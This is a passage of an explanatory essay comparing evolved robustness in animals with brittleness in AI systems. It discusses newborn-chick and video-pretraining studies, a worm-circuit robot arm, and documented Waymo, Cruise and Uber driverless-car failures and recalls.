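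But a chick's experience differs from a photo collection in more than size, because the chick sees one object continuously as it moves around. *Controlled-rearing studies of newborn chicks and deep neural networks* (2021) and *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?* (2023) tried to give networks the same experience by training them only on what a simulated animal would see as it moved around a virtual copy of the chick's chamber. The networks, convolutional in the first study and transformers in the second, also learned to recognise the object from new angles. The transformers, which have less built-in visual structure than convolutional networks, did so by using the order of the images in time.

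The match wasn't perfect, because a chick shows what it recognises by approaching it, whereas the researchers had to train a simple classifier on the network's features, using labelled images that no chick receives. Even so, the result undercuts the most obvious argument from chicks, because if a fairly generic network can learn this from a chick's experience, recognition from new angles doesn't require inherited knowledge of objects. Ordinary classifiers may instead lack a continuous stream of views, which would fit the success of the network trained on many views of the same scenes.

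The findings of *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence* (2024) are harder to explain by experience. Some of the chicks grew up in a virtual world where objects jumped from one hiding place to another while out of sight. They encountered this thousands of times and never saw an object stay where it had disappeared, but they still behaved as if hidden objects stay put. A network trained to predict that world would presumably learn to expect the jumps. The chicks' expectation looks like an innate prior that links old and new situations in a way that training data can't undo. It also makes the chicks rigid, since a learner without the prior would have found the object more often in that world.

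### Physical expectations learned from video

Infants under one year old look longer at events that seem impossible, such as a ball that rolls behind a screen and never comes out. Some psychologists explain this by innate "core knowledge" of objects. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, asked whether a network could acquire similar expectations without any built-in notion of an object. Their model, V-JEPA, learns by filling in hidden parts of ordinary videos. It doesn't predict the missing pixels. It converts the video into a more abstract list of numbers, z, and predicts that instead, which lets it ignore unpredictable details such as the flicker of leaves. At each moment its surprise is the distance between prediction and outcome:

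surprise = ‖z predicted − z observed‖.

The researchers showed V-JEPA pairs of videos that were alike except that one was physically impossible, and counted an answer as correct when the model's predictions were less accurate for the impossible one. Guessing would score 50%. V-JEPA scored 98% on IntPhys, a set of simple computer-generated scenes, and 66% and 62% on two other sets. A model that predicts pixels and two large vision-language models did little better than untrained networks. A version of V-JEPA trained on only 128 hours of video still beat chance on IntPhys. V-JEPA learned some principles much better than others, with no significant gain for collisions or for the rule that solid objects can't pass through each other. All these scores are best cases, because the researchers chose the length of video context that gave each model its highest score.

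Garrido and colleagues conclude that core knowledge doesn't have to be hardwired. Ten months later, Su, LeGris and colleagues tried similar models on IntPhys2, a harder test that adds moving cameras, changing shadows and more natural obstructions (*Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, 2025). The 128-hour version of V-JEPA scored 54%, a larger successor trained on more than 1.7 million hours of video scored 52%, and people scored 96%. To see whether a child's view of the world would help, Su and colleagues also trained a V-JEPA model on 472 hours of video from cameras on three young children's heads, and it scored 50%.

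What V-JEPA had learned about hidden objects apparently didn't transfer when the camera and lighting changed. That doesn't show that people's expectations about hidden objects come from evolution. The child's-eye recordings amount to about 39 days of waking life and leave out what the children felt and did, while Su and colleagues suspect that infants learn physics partly by comparing their own movements with what they see. The 96% also comes from people with years of practice, not from infants.

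The same problem affects comparisons in Animal-AI, a simulated arena in which a player looks for food in tasks adapted from animal psychology. *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris et al., 2022) compared 52 children aged 6 to 10 with 30 programs from an earlier competition. The two groups did about equally well at simple navigation, but the children were much better at taking detours and at finding food that had gone out of sight. In *A little less conversation, a little more action, please* (2024), children also beat the leading language models of the time. Those models are now several generations old, and GPT-6 Astra has since done very well on ARC-AGI-3, whose games assume similar core knowledge, though it received them as text grids. A six-year-old has had both an evolutionary history and six years of experience, so a child's lead doesn't show which of them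 a program lacks. Tests on newborn chicks can separate the two, because a newborn chick has an evolutionary history but almost no experience.

### Surviving what nobody foresaw

The other claim about evolution concerns how selection works rather than what any animal inherits. The economist Frank Knight separated risk, where people can estimate the odds, from uncertainty, where they can't list the possible events. Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues (2025) argue in *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning* that machine learning deals only with risk. Developers collect the situations they can anticipate, train one policy to do as well as possible on them, and deploy it in a world where situations they didn't anticipate keep arising. Evolution keeps generating varied organisms without anticipating what they will face, and those that can't cope die out.

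A small example shows why the two procedures can favour different solutions. Suppose a plant comes in two types. All of type A's seeds sprout every year, so it triples in a normal year and leaves no descendants in a drought. Type B keeps some seeds dormant, so it doubles in a normal year and halves in a drought. If one year in ten is dry, the average yearly growth is

A: 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 0 = 2.7 and B: 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 1.85.

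A training procedure that maximizes the average would choose A, but only B survives the first drought. If the training data came from nine wet years, A would look even better, and data from more wet years would never correct the preference for A.

Droughts are a known risk, so a careful developer could add them to the training data with a heavy penalty for extinction. Lehman and colleagues are concerned with events that nobody would think to add. Reserve capacity that doesn't help during training takes up resources, so training tends to remove it, just as an airline that planned only for uneventful flights would carry no spare fuel. Lehman and colleagues attribute evolution's robustness to four conditions: selection continues over very long periods, organisms keep diversifying, each new species creates unexpected problems for the others, and every part of an organism can change, including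 the way it learns.

They also doubt that more data and better generalization will be enough. Suppose a network has learned to separate edible from deadly mushrooms by cap size and thickness. The network will classify an unknown species as safe if its measurements fall among the edible ones, but a sensible forager would leave it alone because a wrong guess could be fatal. In a case like this, the better the network is at extending familiar patterns, the more confidently it makes the mistake.

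Lehman and colleagues' main biological example is the zebra mussel, which reached the Great Lakes from Europe in ships' ballast tanks in the 1980s and quickly outcompeted native species. But people notice the invaders that thrive, while species that arrived the same way and died out left few traces. A robust lineage can also consist of individuals that aren't robust. Type B survives the drought because some of its seeds stayed in the ground, but the ones that sprouted still died. Someone who buys a household robot wants that particular robot to cope, not one of its thousand variants. Lehman and colleagues could answer that selection also produced brains that learn and improvise within a single life, but then that ability to learn needs explaining, and a machine might acquire it some other way. They propose research on training by variation and filtering, but report no experiment in which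 such training makes a machine handle unforeseen situations better.

### Evolution as another way of fitting data

Hasson and colleagues reject the contrast between evolution and training because they see both as blind fitting processes. Mutation supplies variety, as a broad training set does, and natural selection plays the role of the training objective. Neither process involves working out why a solution succeeds. On this view, networks and organisms should fail in the same way. A network fails outside the range of its data, and an organism may die when moved out of the niche its species has adapted to.

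This is mainly a reply to the claim about surviving unforeseen situations. Hasson and colleagues accept that the genome may impose very strong priors on learning, but they deny that a child's experience is too poor to learn from. A child may see thousands of examples of many everyday categories in a year and hear several million words.

The zebra mussel shows why the argument is hard to settle with examples. The Great Lakes were new to the mussels, but they are fresh water with plankton, so Hasson and colleagues could say the lakes fell within the range of conditions earlier generations had lived in. Lehman and colleagues could say that no earlier generation had met those competitors or clung to those water pipes. Both accounts fit every outcome unless someone can measure how different a place is before seeing what survives there.

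### What pretraining leaves out

If evolution is a kind of fitting, perhaps a large enough training run can substitute for it. Zador himself suggests that "supervised evolution" would describe the training of networks about as well as "supervised learning", because training has to extract both what an animal's ancestors learned and what the animal learns for itself. On this view, it is unfair to compare the millions of examples a network needs with the few a child needs. In a 2025 interview, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy similarly called pretraining a crude version of evolution.

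Pretraining on the web gives a network knowledge that it can use in many later tasks, as inherited structure would. But this knowledge helps a robot much less with how to move than with what to do, whereas natural selection worked on bodies that had to move. Hans Moravec, a robotics pioneer whom Zador quotes, thought that the sensory and motor parts of the human brain hold a billion years of evolutionary experience, and that abstract reasoning is a recent addition that only seems difficult because people are new to it. Pretraining develops abstract reasoning before sensory and motor skills, which would explain why the same generation of systems can master unfamiliar puzzle games and still miss a grocery item that has moved 28 cm.

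Developers can add experience of action by training on robot recordings, and they already do. This isn't guaranteed to fill the gap, since earlier robot training helped π0 with one arm but made almost no difference with two. However, all existing robot data is tiny compared with the experience that shaped animals through natural selection.

Evolution also shaped how animals learn, including what they find rewarding and which neural connections can change. Ordinary pretraining adjusts only a network's weights and leaves the learning process to engineers. On the photographs, the networks with artificial genomes started at a higher level but then improved at the same pace as other networks, which suggests that a network can have a better starting point without being a better learner.

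Pretraining also has no consequences. A language model learns to predict the next word, and its loss is calculated the same way whether the word concerns a poison or a hat. Later training with rewards adds consequences, but only in situations developers have set up, which is the limitation Lehman and colleagues describe.

The lack of a genomic bottleneck is probably the least important of these omissions. Pretraining passes on all of a network's weights without compressing them into a short set of rules, and in the house-number test this worked as well as compressing them. Pretraining also passes on a large part of what people have written, which no genome can do. A substitute for evolution doesn't have to contain the same things if it supplies the assumptions a new situation requires, but the evidence so far is that pretraining doesn't supply them for physical action.

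### A robot arm with a worm's nervous system

Engineers can copy an evolved nervous system instead of imitating evolution itself. In September 2026, Qian, Zhang and colleagues put a simulation of part of the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans* into the controller of a robot arm (*A Biophysically Detailed C. elegans Circuit as a Task-Agnostic Dynamical Core*). The circuit has 136 neurons and 1,901 connections. A small network compresses the camera images into 15 electric currents, which go into the worm's sensory neurons. Voltages spread through the circuit, and another small network uses the state of its 80 motor neurons and some information directly from the images to produce the arm's next movements. Training on demonstrations adjusts the two small networks but not the connections in the worm circuit.

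The real arm had to push a cup from a fixed starting pose. The researchers compared the worm circuit with two standard policies: ACT, a transformer that plans movements in chunks, and a diffusion policy, which turns random numbers into movements step by step.

| Successes in 20 trials | Worm circuit | ACT | Diffusion policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disturbance | 18 | 16 | 14 |
| Three lights switched off | 15 | 8 | 0 |
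| Objects moved | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Range over all four disturbances | 15–16 | 8–14 | 0–12 |

The other two disturbances were image noise and a green cloth in the background. The team also replaced the worm circuit with a plain feedforward network, a recurrent network, a transformer and a "reservoir" (a recurrent network with fixed random connections), keeping the rest of the design and the training data the same. None of the replacements got above 45%, and they failed most or all of the disturbed trials. In four simulated tasks with noisy images, the worm circuit succeeded in 90% to 100% of trials, and ACT in at most 26%.

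The differences are large, but the hardware test covered one task, and 15 successes in 20 trials are compatible with a true success rate of about 53% to 89%. Qian and colleagues don't say how far they moved the objects. If they moved them only a short distance, a controller that repeated nearly the same push every time would do well, and it would look robust to noise and darkness because it hardly depended on the camera.

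The evolved wiring can't have contributed any knowledge of cups, since the worm has neither arms nor eyes. If the wiring helps, it must do so through some general property, such as a tendency to return to the same pattern of activity after a disturbance. The paper offers some evidence of this. When the images became noisy, the worm circuit's activity stayed close to its usual pattern, while activity in the replacement networks drifted away from theirs. But the simulated neurons are also far more detailed than the units in those networks. A real neuron's voltage takes time to change, which smooths out rapid noise, and it can't rise without limit, which might soften the effect of a change in lighting. Either property could make a controller steadier, regardless of the wiring.

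The reservoir shows that fixed connections alone don't produce the effect, but it changed both the neurons and the wiring. Another comparison system, the neural circuit policy, takes its layout from the worm but uses much simpler neurons. It succeeded in only 8% to 46% of the simulated trials with noise, which hints that the detailed neurons matter more than the layout, although it also had its own connections to the camera and arm. Qian and colleagues didn't report the decisive control, which would keep the 136 detailed neurons and shuffle the connections among them, as Shuvaev and colleagues did with their digit network. If the shuffled circuit pushed the cup just as reliably, the gain would come from the physics of neurons, and engineers could reproduce it without any evolutionary history. If it failed, the worm's wiring would be the best evidence so far that evolved structure can make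 a machine less brittle. That result still wouldn't support the genomic bottleneck, because the worm is the only animal in this debate whose genome is large enough to specify every connection.

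## Driverless cars when the road stops being routine

A driverless taxi meets novel situations in traffic, with passengers inside and other people in the way, and it has to do something even when its software can't find a good response. When a robot arm misses a cup, by contrast, someone can put the cup back and start the next trial. Failures of driverless taxis can lead to official investigations and recalls, so they are better documented publicly than those of most robots.

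Most of the recent evidence concerns Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, because it runs the largest American fleet. Driverless cars combine neural networks with rules that engineers wrote, and companies rarely disclose which of the two caused a particular mistake. A failure on the road can therefore show that the whole system is brittle without showing that a network was at fault.

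### How the car chooses what to do

A driverless car may run only under approved conditions, such as certain streets, speeds and weather. Waymo describes its cars as Level 4 on the industry's scale of automation. A Level 4 system does all the driving within those limits, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the federal board that investigates transport accidents. Nobody has to take over when something goes wrong, so the system must also bring the car to a safe stop by itself.

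Within its limits, the car repeats three steps many times a second. Perception turns readings from cameras and other sensors into a list of objects with positions and speeds. Prediction estimates where each object will go next. Planning then picks a path, weighing progress against traffic law and the risk of a collision. At a stopped school bus, for example, perception must pick out the flashing lights, prediction must allow for a child stepping out, and planning must keep the car still until the lights go off. A mistake at any step can send the car past the bus.

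If no path looks good enough, the car can stop in its lane or pull over. It can also send a question to a remote assistant, a person who gives information or advice while the car continues to drive itself. The quality of that advice depends on the person giving it, and Markey (2026), a US senator who investigated these operations, found that companies' standards and qualifications for the job vary widely. Both fallbacks also depend on some form of novelty detection, because a car that is confident in a wrong decision won't stop or ask for help.

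### When stopping gets in the way

Stopping is a good response to a child in the road, because a stationary car is unlikely to hit anyone. But if the car stops on a freeway, the driver behind may not stop in time, and if it stops on the only street to a burning building, it delays the fire engine. The car has to understand the scene around it to choose a safe place to stop, and it may be stopping because it doesn't understand that scene.

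A stop that is reasonable for a single car can mislead the cars and drivers behind it, as happened in 2024. According to The San Francisco Standard's *Waymo, newly unleashed on freeways, causes chaos on 101 ramp* (2024), a Waymo returning to its depot reached a closed road. The only other route was the freeway, which the company's cars could use only with a human driver at the time. The car pulled over among the traffic cones, out of the traffic lane, and five more Waymos and several human drivers followed it into the closure. Waymo's staff needed about half an hour to clear the lanes.

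Stopping too readily also causes harm. A TechCrunch investigation, described in Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride*, found that sudden braking, often for debris that wasn't there, was the most common cause of injury among people testing driverless cars. In Wuhan, China, a malfunction stopped at least 100 robotaxis in the middle of the road.

Developers therefore have to balance keeping the car still when it is unsure against keeping it out of other people's way. In several of the best-documented failures, the car moved when it should have stayed still.

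### What went wrong in each kind of case

The table lists the step that seems to have failed in each case and the basis for thinking so. A recall filing counts as documentation, but it is the manufacturer's own account.

| Situation | Step that seems to have failed | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian away from a crossing, 2018 | Classification, prediction and a built-in delay | Federal investigation |
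| Person trapped under the car, 2023 | Perception, then the choice of fallback | Recall filing |
| Dead traffic lights, 2025 | Remote assistance | Company statement |
| School buses, autumn 2025 | Prediction, then planning | Recall filing |
| Flooded road, 2026 | Planning | Inferred from events in a recall filing |
| Smoke, 2026 | Perception | Press account of a recall |
| Emergency scenes, 2026 | Unclear | Press accounts of what the cars did |
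| Officer directing traffic, 2026 | Memory of the officer's order | Inferred from a press summary of a recall filing |
| Police slowing freeway traffic, 2026 | Interpretation of the police car's movements | Inferred from video |
| Closed freeway lanes, spring 2026 | Perception, planning or both | Recall filing |

In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The NTSB's 2019 report found that the sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The car was travelling at about 44 mph and was more than 100 metres away, and hard braking would have stopped it in about 30 metres. But the software kept changing its classification of her between vehicle, unknown object and bicycle, and with each change it discarded the record of her movement that it needed to predict her path. The design did not account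 for people crossing outside a crosswalk. When the software registered an imminent collision, 1.2 seconds were left, and it then delayed braking for one second because engineers had added a pause to prevent braking for false alarms. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the safety driver's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone.

Today's cars respond much sooner to people in unexpected places. In January 2026, a nine-year-old girl in Santa Monica ran into the road from behind a double-parked SUV. Waymo said its car detected her immediately and braked from 17 mph to under 6 before hitting her, according to Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* (2026). She had minor injuries. Waymo also claims that an attentive human driver would have hit her harder, but federal investigators have not yet reported on that claim.

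In October 2023, a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, used the wrong fallback after a collision in San Francisco. A human driver hit a woman and threw her into the robotaxi's path. The robotaxi braked, struck her and stopped with her underneath, then pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise explained in its recall filing that the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, after which the car was supposed to clear the lane. Pulling over after a minor bump avoids blocking traffic, but a person who had just hit a pedestrian would get out and look before moving the car.

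On 20 December 2025, a power cut left traffic lights dark across much of San Francisco, and Waymo cars stopped in the streets. Waymo explained that its cars treat a dead light as a four-way stop and had crossed more than 7,000 dead lights that day. But the cars sometimes send a request to remote assistance for confirmation, and so many sent requests at once that the replies came late.

Suppose the advisers can answer 60 questions a minute and the cars normally send 50. If a power cut doubles the questions to 100, the backlog grows by 40 a minute, and after ten minutes a new question waits almost seven minutes for an answer. A small staff can serve a large fleet only if the cars need help at different times, but a power cut makes many of them need it at once, just as moving a camera changes all of a network's inputs at once.

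In April 2026, an unoccupied Waymo came to a flooded section of a Texas road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a recall filing published by the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove in. Its perception therefore worked, but the filing doesn't explain why it continued. The defect occurs only on faster roads, where a stopped car is more likely to be hit from behind, so the software may have given too much weight to that danger. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, recalled over a hundred vehicles in July 2026 for a different problem. They failed to identify smoke, and one had driven into an active emergency, according to Engadget.

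Many reports describe driverless cars getting in the way of emergency crews, but few explain why it happened. In May 2026, a Waymo in Dallas partly blocked the route of fire trucks heading for a burning apartment building, according to Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026). ZURB's *NHTSA to robotaxi makers*, an article by a design firm, cites a TechCrunch count of at least six cases in which emergency workers had to take control of a Waymo and move it, once during the response to a mass shooting. A car in the way of an ambulance may have failed to recognise the siren, or it may have recognised it and stopped in the wrong place. These two faults would need quite different remedies.

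A police officer's hand signal can still apply after a driverless car loses sight of the officer. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* summarizes a filing about a collision on 8 May 2026. An officer signalled a Waymo to stop, and it did. Crossing traffic then briefly hid the officer, the intersection looked clear, and the car moved forward and hit a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. Chicks expect a hidden object to stay where it was, but this car apparently didn't keep following the order once the officer was hidden. The summary doesn't establish whether the software lost track of the officer, the order or both.

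On 6 November 2026, a Waymo on a San Francisco freeway tried to get past highway patrol cars that were carrying out a traffic break. In a traffic break, a police car with flashing lights weaves slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back, usually so that a crew can clear something from the road ahead. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, the motoring journalist Mack Hogan recalls first encountering one after moving to California, without ever having heard of the manoeuvre. Hogan was confused, but slowed down and stayed behind the police car because an officer swerving with the lights on probably didn't want to be overtaken. This is only one driver's memory, but it is a good example of flexible integration, because Hogan had no rule for the manoeuvre and worked out what to do from general knowledge about police.

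Closed freeway lanes caused the most persistent trouble. On two days in April 2026, six Waymos in Phoenix drove past signs for closed ramps into construction zones. On 18 May, seven more in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones into lanes where work was going on. According to the recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software didn't recognise the construction zone, gave too much weight to avoiding other dangers on the freeway, or both. The filing doesn't specify how often each fault occurred.

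If the car often detects the hazard, better perception won't be enough. The flooded road is the clearest example, since the car detected the water before it drove in. The claim that machines handle novel stimuli poorly fits this case only if "handle" includes deciding how to respond to a stimulus as well as recognizing it.

### Whether "edge case" describes the road or the test plan

The industry calls such events edge cases, which Entrepreneur's *Waymo Has Nearly 4,000 Cars on the Road* describes as situations so unusual that nobody thought to program the car for them. Its example is the Fourth of July in San Francisco, where more than 100,000 people had gathered for the fireworks. Waymos blocked intersections as the crowd went home, and at least two drove over exploding fireworks.

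Four days later, Jonathan Morrison, the head of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), wrote to the developers of driverless cars. He described a "clear pattern" of cars driving into emergency scenes, blocking ambulances and firefighters, and failing to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones (NHTSA, 2026). He rejected the industry's term, writing that emergency scenes "are not rare or extreme 'edge cases.'" He called the failures a functional insufficiency, an engineering term for a danger caused by the limits of a design rather than a broken part. He named no company, and said the agency would meet developers by the end of the month to hear their solutions.

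An emergency rare enough for a driving instructor to reasonably ignore can be routine for a company with a large fleet. If a particular kind of emergency scene turns up once in a million miles, someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would meet it about once in 83 years. Waymo's fleet was driving 2 million miles a week in 2025, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025), so it would meet the same scene about twice a week.

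A situation can also be common in the world but novel for the car, because novelty depends on what the system was trained and designed to handle. An "edge case" of this kind reflects a gap in the developer's preparation more than anything odd about the road. Every American state requires drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing lights, and the Fourth of July falls on the same date each year. Even the closures that the cars in Phoenix handled badly were planned in advance, and part of Waymo's remedy was to improve how it finds out about planned closures.

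The developers still have a point, because emergency scenes are common but vary so much that no test plan can include every arrangement of fire engines, hoses, cones and bystanders. The May collision required an officer, crossing traffic that hid the officer, and another vehicle behind an obstruction, all within a few seconds. A developer who tests each of these separately may never test the combination. But a general rule, such as obeying the last order until someone cancels it, would have covered the collision without anyone foreseeing its details. Human drivers presumably rely on many such rules, and Morrison's complaint is fair wherever one of them would have been enough.

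### Repair by software update

To recall most driverless cars, the company files a report with NHTSA and sends new software to its fleet, without bringing the cars into a garage. A lesson from one car therefore reaches thousands of others within days, while a human driver's lesson helps only that driver. Updates also spread new faults just as quickly, as Waymo found with school buses.

Waymo's cars had long followed a rule to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including buses. In August 2025, the company released software that changed how the car predicts what other road users intend to do. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the new predictions sometimes led the software to treat a car stopped for a school bus as holding up the bus or another priority vehicle. The car then drove on to get out of the way while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop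 arm was still out. Together, the old rule and the new predictions produced a fault that, by Waymo's account, hadn't appeared before.

Waymo found the cause in October and updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. It reported no collisions. The new software no longer prioritized getting out of the way over staying stopped for a school bus. But according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software*, the school district in Austin, Texas, reported that Waymo received a twentieth citation after saying the software was fixed.

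On 12 January 2026, another Waymo in Austin passed a school bus for a different reason. According to NTSB investigators, the car stopped and sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An adviser in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Until then, the car had handled the situation well by stopping and sending the right question. No change to its rule about priority vehicles would have prevented the adviser's mistake. Five human drivers also passed the bus during that stop.

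NHTSA opened an inquiry in November 2026 into whether the 2025 update had worked. The inquiry covers 2,895 cars, and most of the known incidents happened after the update, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

Neither fact is conclusive. The faulty software was in wide use for about two months, whereas the period after the update lasted almost a year. Suppose there were six incidents a month before the update and two a month during the nine school months after it. There would be 12 incidents before and 18 after, so 60% would have come after the update even though it cut the rate by two thirds. On the other hand, Waymo's record since March includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run, and a car can pass a bus without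 receiving a citation.

Tests can't easily prove that a fault has gone, either. If a car passes n independent tests without a failure, the true failure rate p could still be as high as the value at which so lucky a run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

After a driverless car has handled 300 school buses without a mistake, its failure rate could still be as high as 1%. Lowering that upper limit to one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 faultless encounters, as varied as the ones on real streets. Simulation can provide that many encounters, but it may leave out the conditions that would cause the next failure.

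The repair for closed freeway lanes worked less well. By 29 June 2026, Waymo had updated all its driverless cars with software meant to recognise construction zones better and give them higher priority. AutoSpies counts eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November. Two days later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways. According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, the department called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" and noted that the latest incidents came after Waymo's corrections. Waymo then suspended freeway trips in its other markets.

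On 19 November, Waymo filed two recalls that covered its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One concerned officers directing traffic, and Waymo had completed the update for it on 6 November. The other concerned closed freeway lanes and had no software fix when Waymo announced the recall, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. It isn't known whether the June update left some of the original faults in place or whether the autumn incidents had new causes.

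Waymo has responded by keeping its cars off freeways for now. It took a similar approach to floods, using weather controls and altered maps to exclude places where a fast road was likely to be under water. Such restrictions are quick to impose and can be very effective, but they don't make the car better at handling water or cones. They also require people to predict where trouble will occur. After introducing the first flood restrictions in April, Waymo still had to pause service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were entering flooded streets.

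Like the other repairs, these required people to find the fault, choose the response and install it. The fleet improves with experience, but the learning happens between software releases, which is too late to help a car that is already in the water.

### Crash rates and unusual scenes

The crash statistics look much better than the list of incidents. By Waymo's own figures in 2026, its cars had 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers. In late 2025, the company claimed 91% fewer serious-injury crashes and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians.

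Independent figures also favour Waymo, though by a smaller margin. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded research body, found that Waymo's cars were in roughly 65% fewer crashes than human drivers in 2025, according to Engadget. Waymo's 94% figure is for serious injuries, so the two don't conflict. NPR also mentions analyses by the news site Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI that support the claim that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers. Tesla's robotaxis, however, had more accidents than human drivers during their introduction in Austin.

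A fleet can crash less than people overall and still be worse in unusual scenes, because unusual scenes make up so little of its driving. Suppose they account for one mile in 1,000. Human drivers have 4 crashes per million ordinary miles and 10 per million unusual ones, while driverless cars have 1 and 50. The overall rates per million miles are then

people: 0.999 × 4 + 0.001 × 10 = 4.01 and cars: 0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × 50 = 1.05.

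Suppose driverless cars have 74% fewer crashes than human drivers overall, but five times as many in unusual scenes. The cars are brittle despite their good average, but the average is still a sound guide for someone who wants to avoid being hurt in a crash. That person should prefer the driverless cars, because most crashes happen in ordinary traffic, when a driver is tired, drunk or looking at a phone.

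Many failures in unusual scenes never enter the crash statistics. Waymo reported no collisions from the school-bus fault or the closed freeway lanes. A car that delays an ambulance by three minutes may cause a death without hitting anyone. Comparisons with human drivers also depend on the conditions in which driverless cars are allowed to operate. If a company withdraws its cars from flooded roads, their crash rate may fall while people continue to drive there, so a fair comparison needs human crashes from the same places and weather.

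Counting incidents has the opposite weakness, because it can make the cars seem to be getting worse while their crash rate is falling. Accidents involving Waymos in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the company put more cars on the road, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026), but the newspaper's analysis of federal data found that crashes per million miles were falling.

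For unusual scenes, even miles are the wrong measure. The rate that matters is

failure rate = failures / encounters with that kind of scene.

Waymo's cars in Austin were committing an average of 1.5 school-bus violations a week by late November 2025, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Waymo issuing recall over safety concerns involving school buses*. That would be a failure rate of 1% if they met 150 stopped buses a week, but only 0.1% if they met 1,500. Waymo claims that its November update made the cars better than human drivers around school buses. This may be true, but nobody can check it without knowing how many buses the cars met.

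The count of failures is also uncertain, because it depends on which ones are recorded. Cameras on a school bus's stop arms record every car that passes illegally, but a car that waits too long at an empty intersection may annoy one driver and leave no record. When NHTSA first investigated Waymo cars passing school buses, it had only one news report. From the fleet's 100 million miles and discussions with Waymo, it correctly concluded that there had probably been other incidents.

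The missing figure could be calculated for school buses, at least. Waymo could publish how many stopped buses its cars approached and how many they passed. The cameras on Austin's buses also record human drivers, so the district could work out what share of those drivers fail to stop for the same buses.
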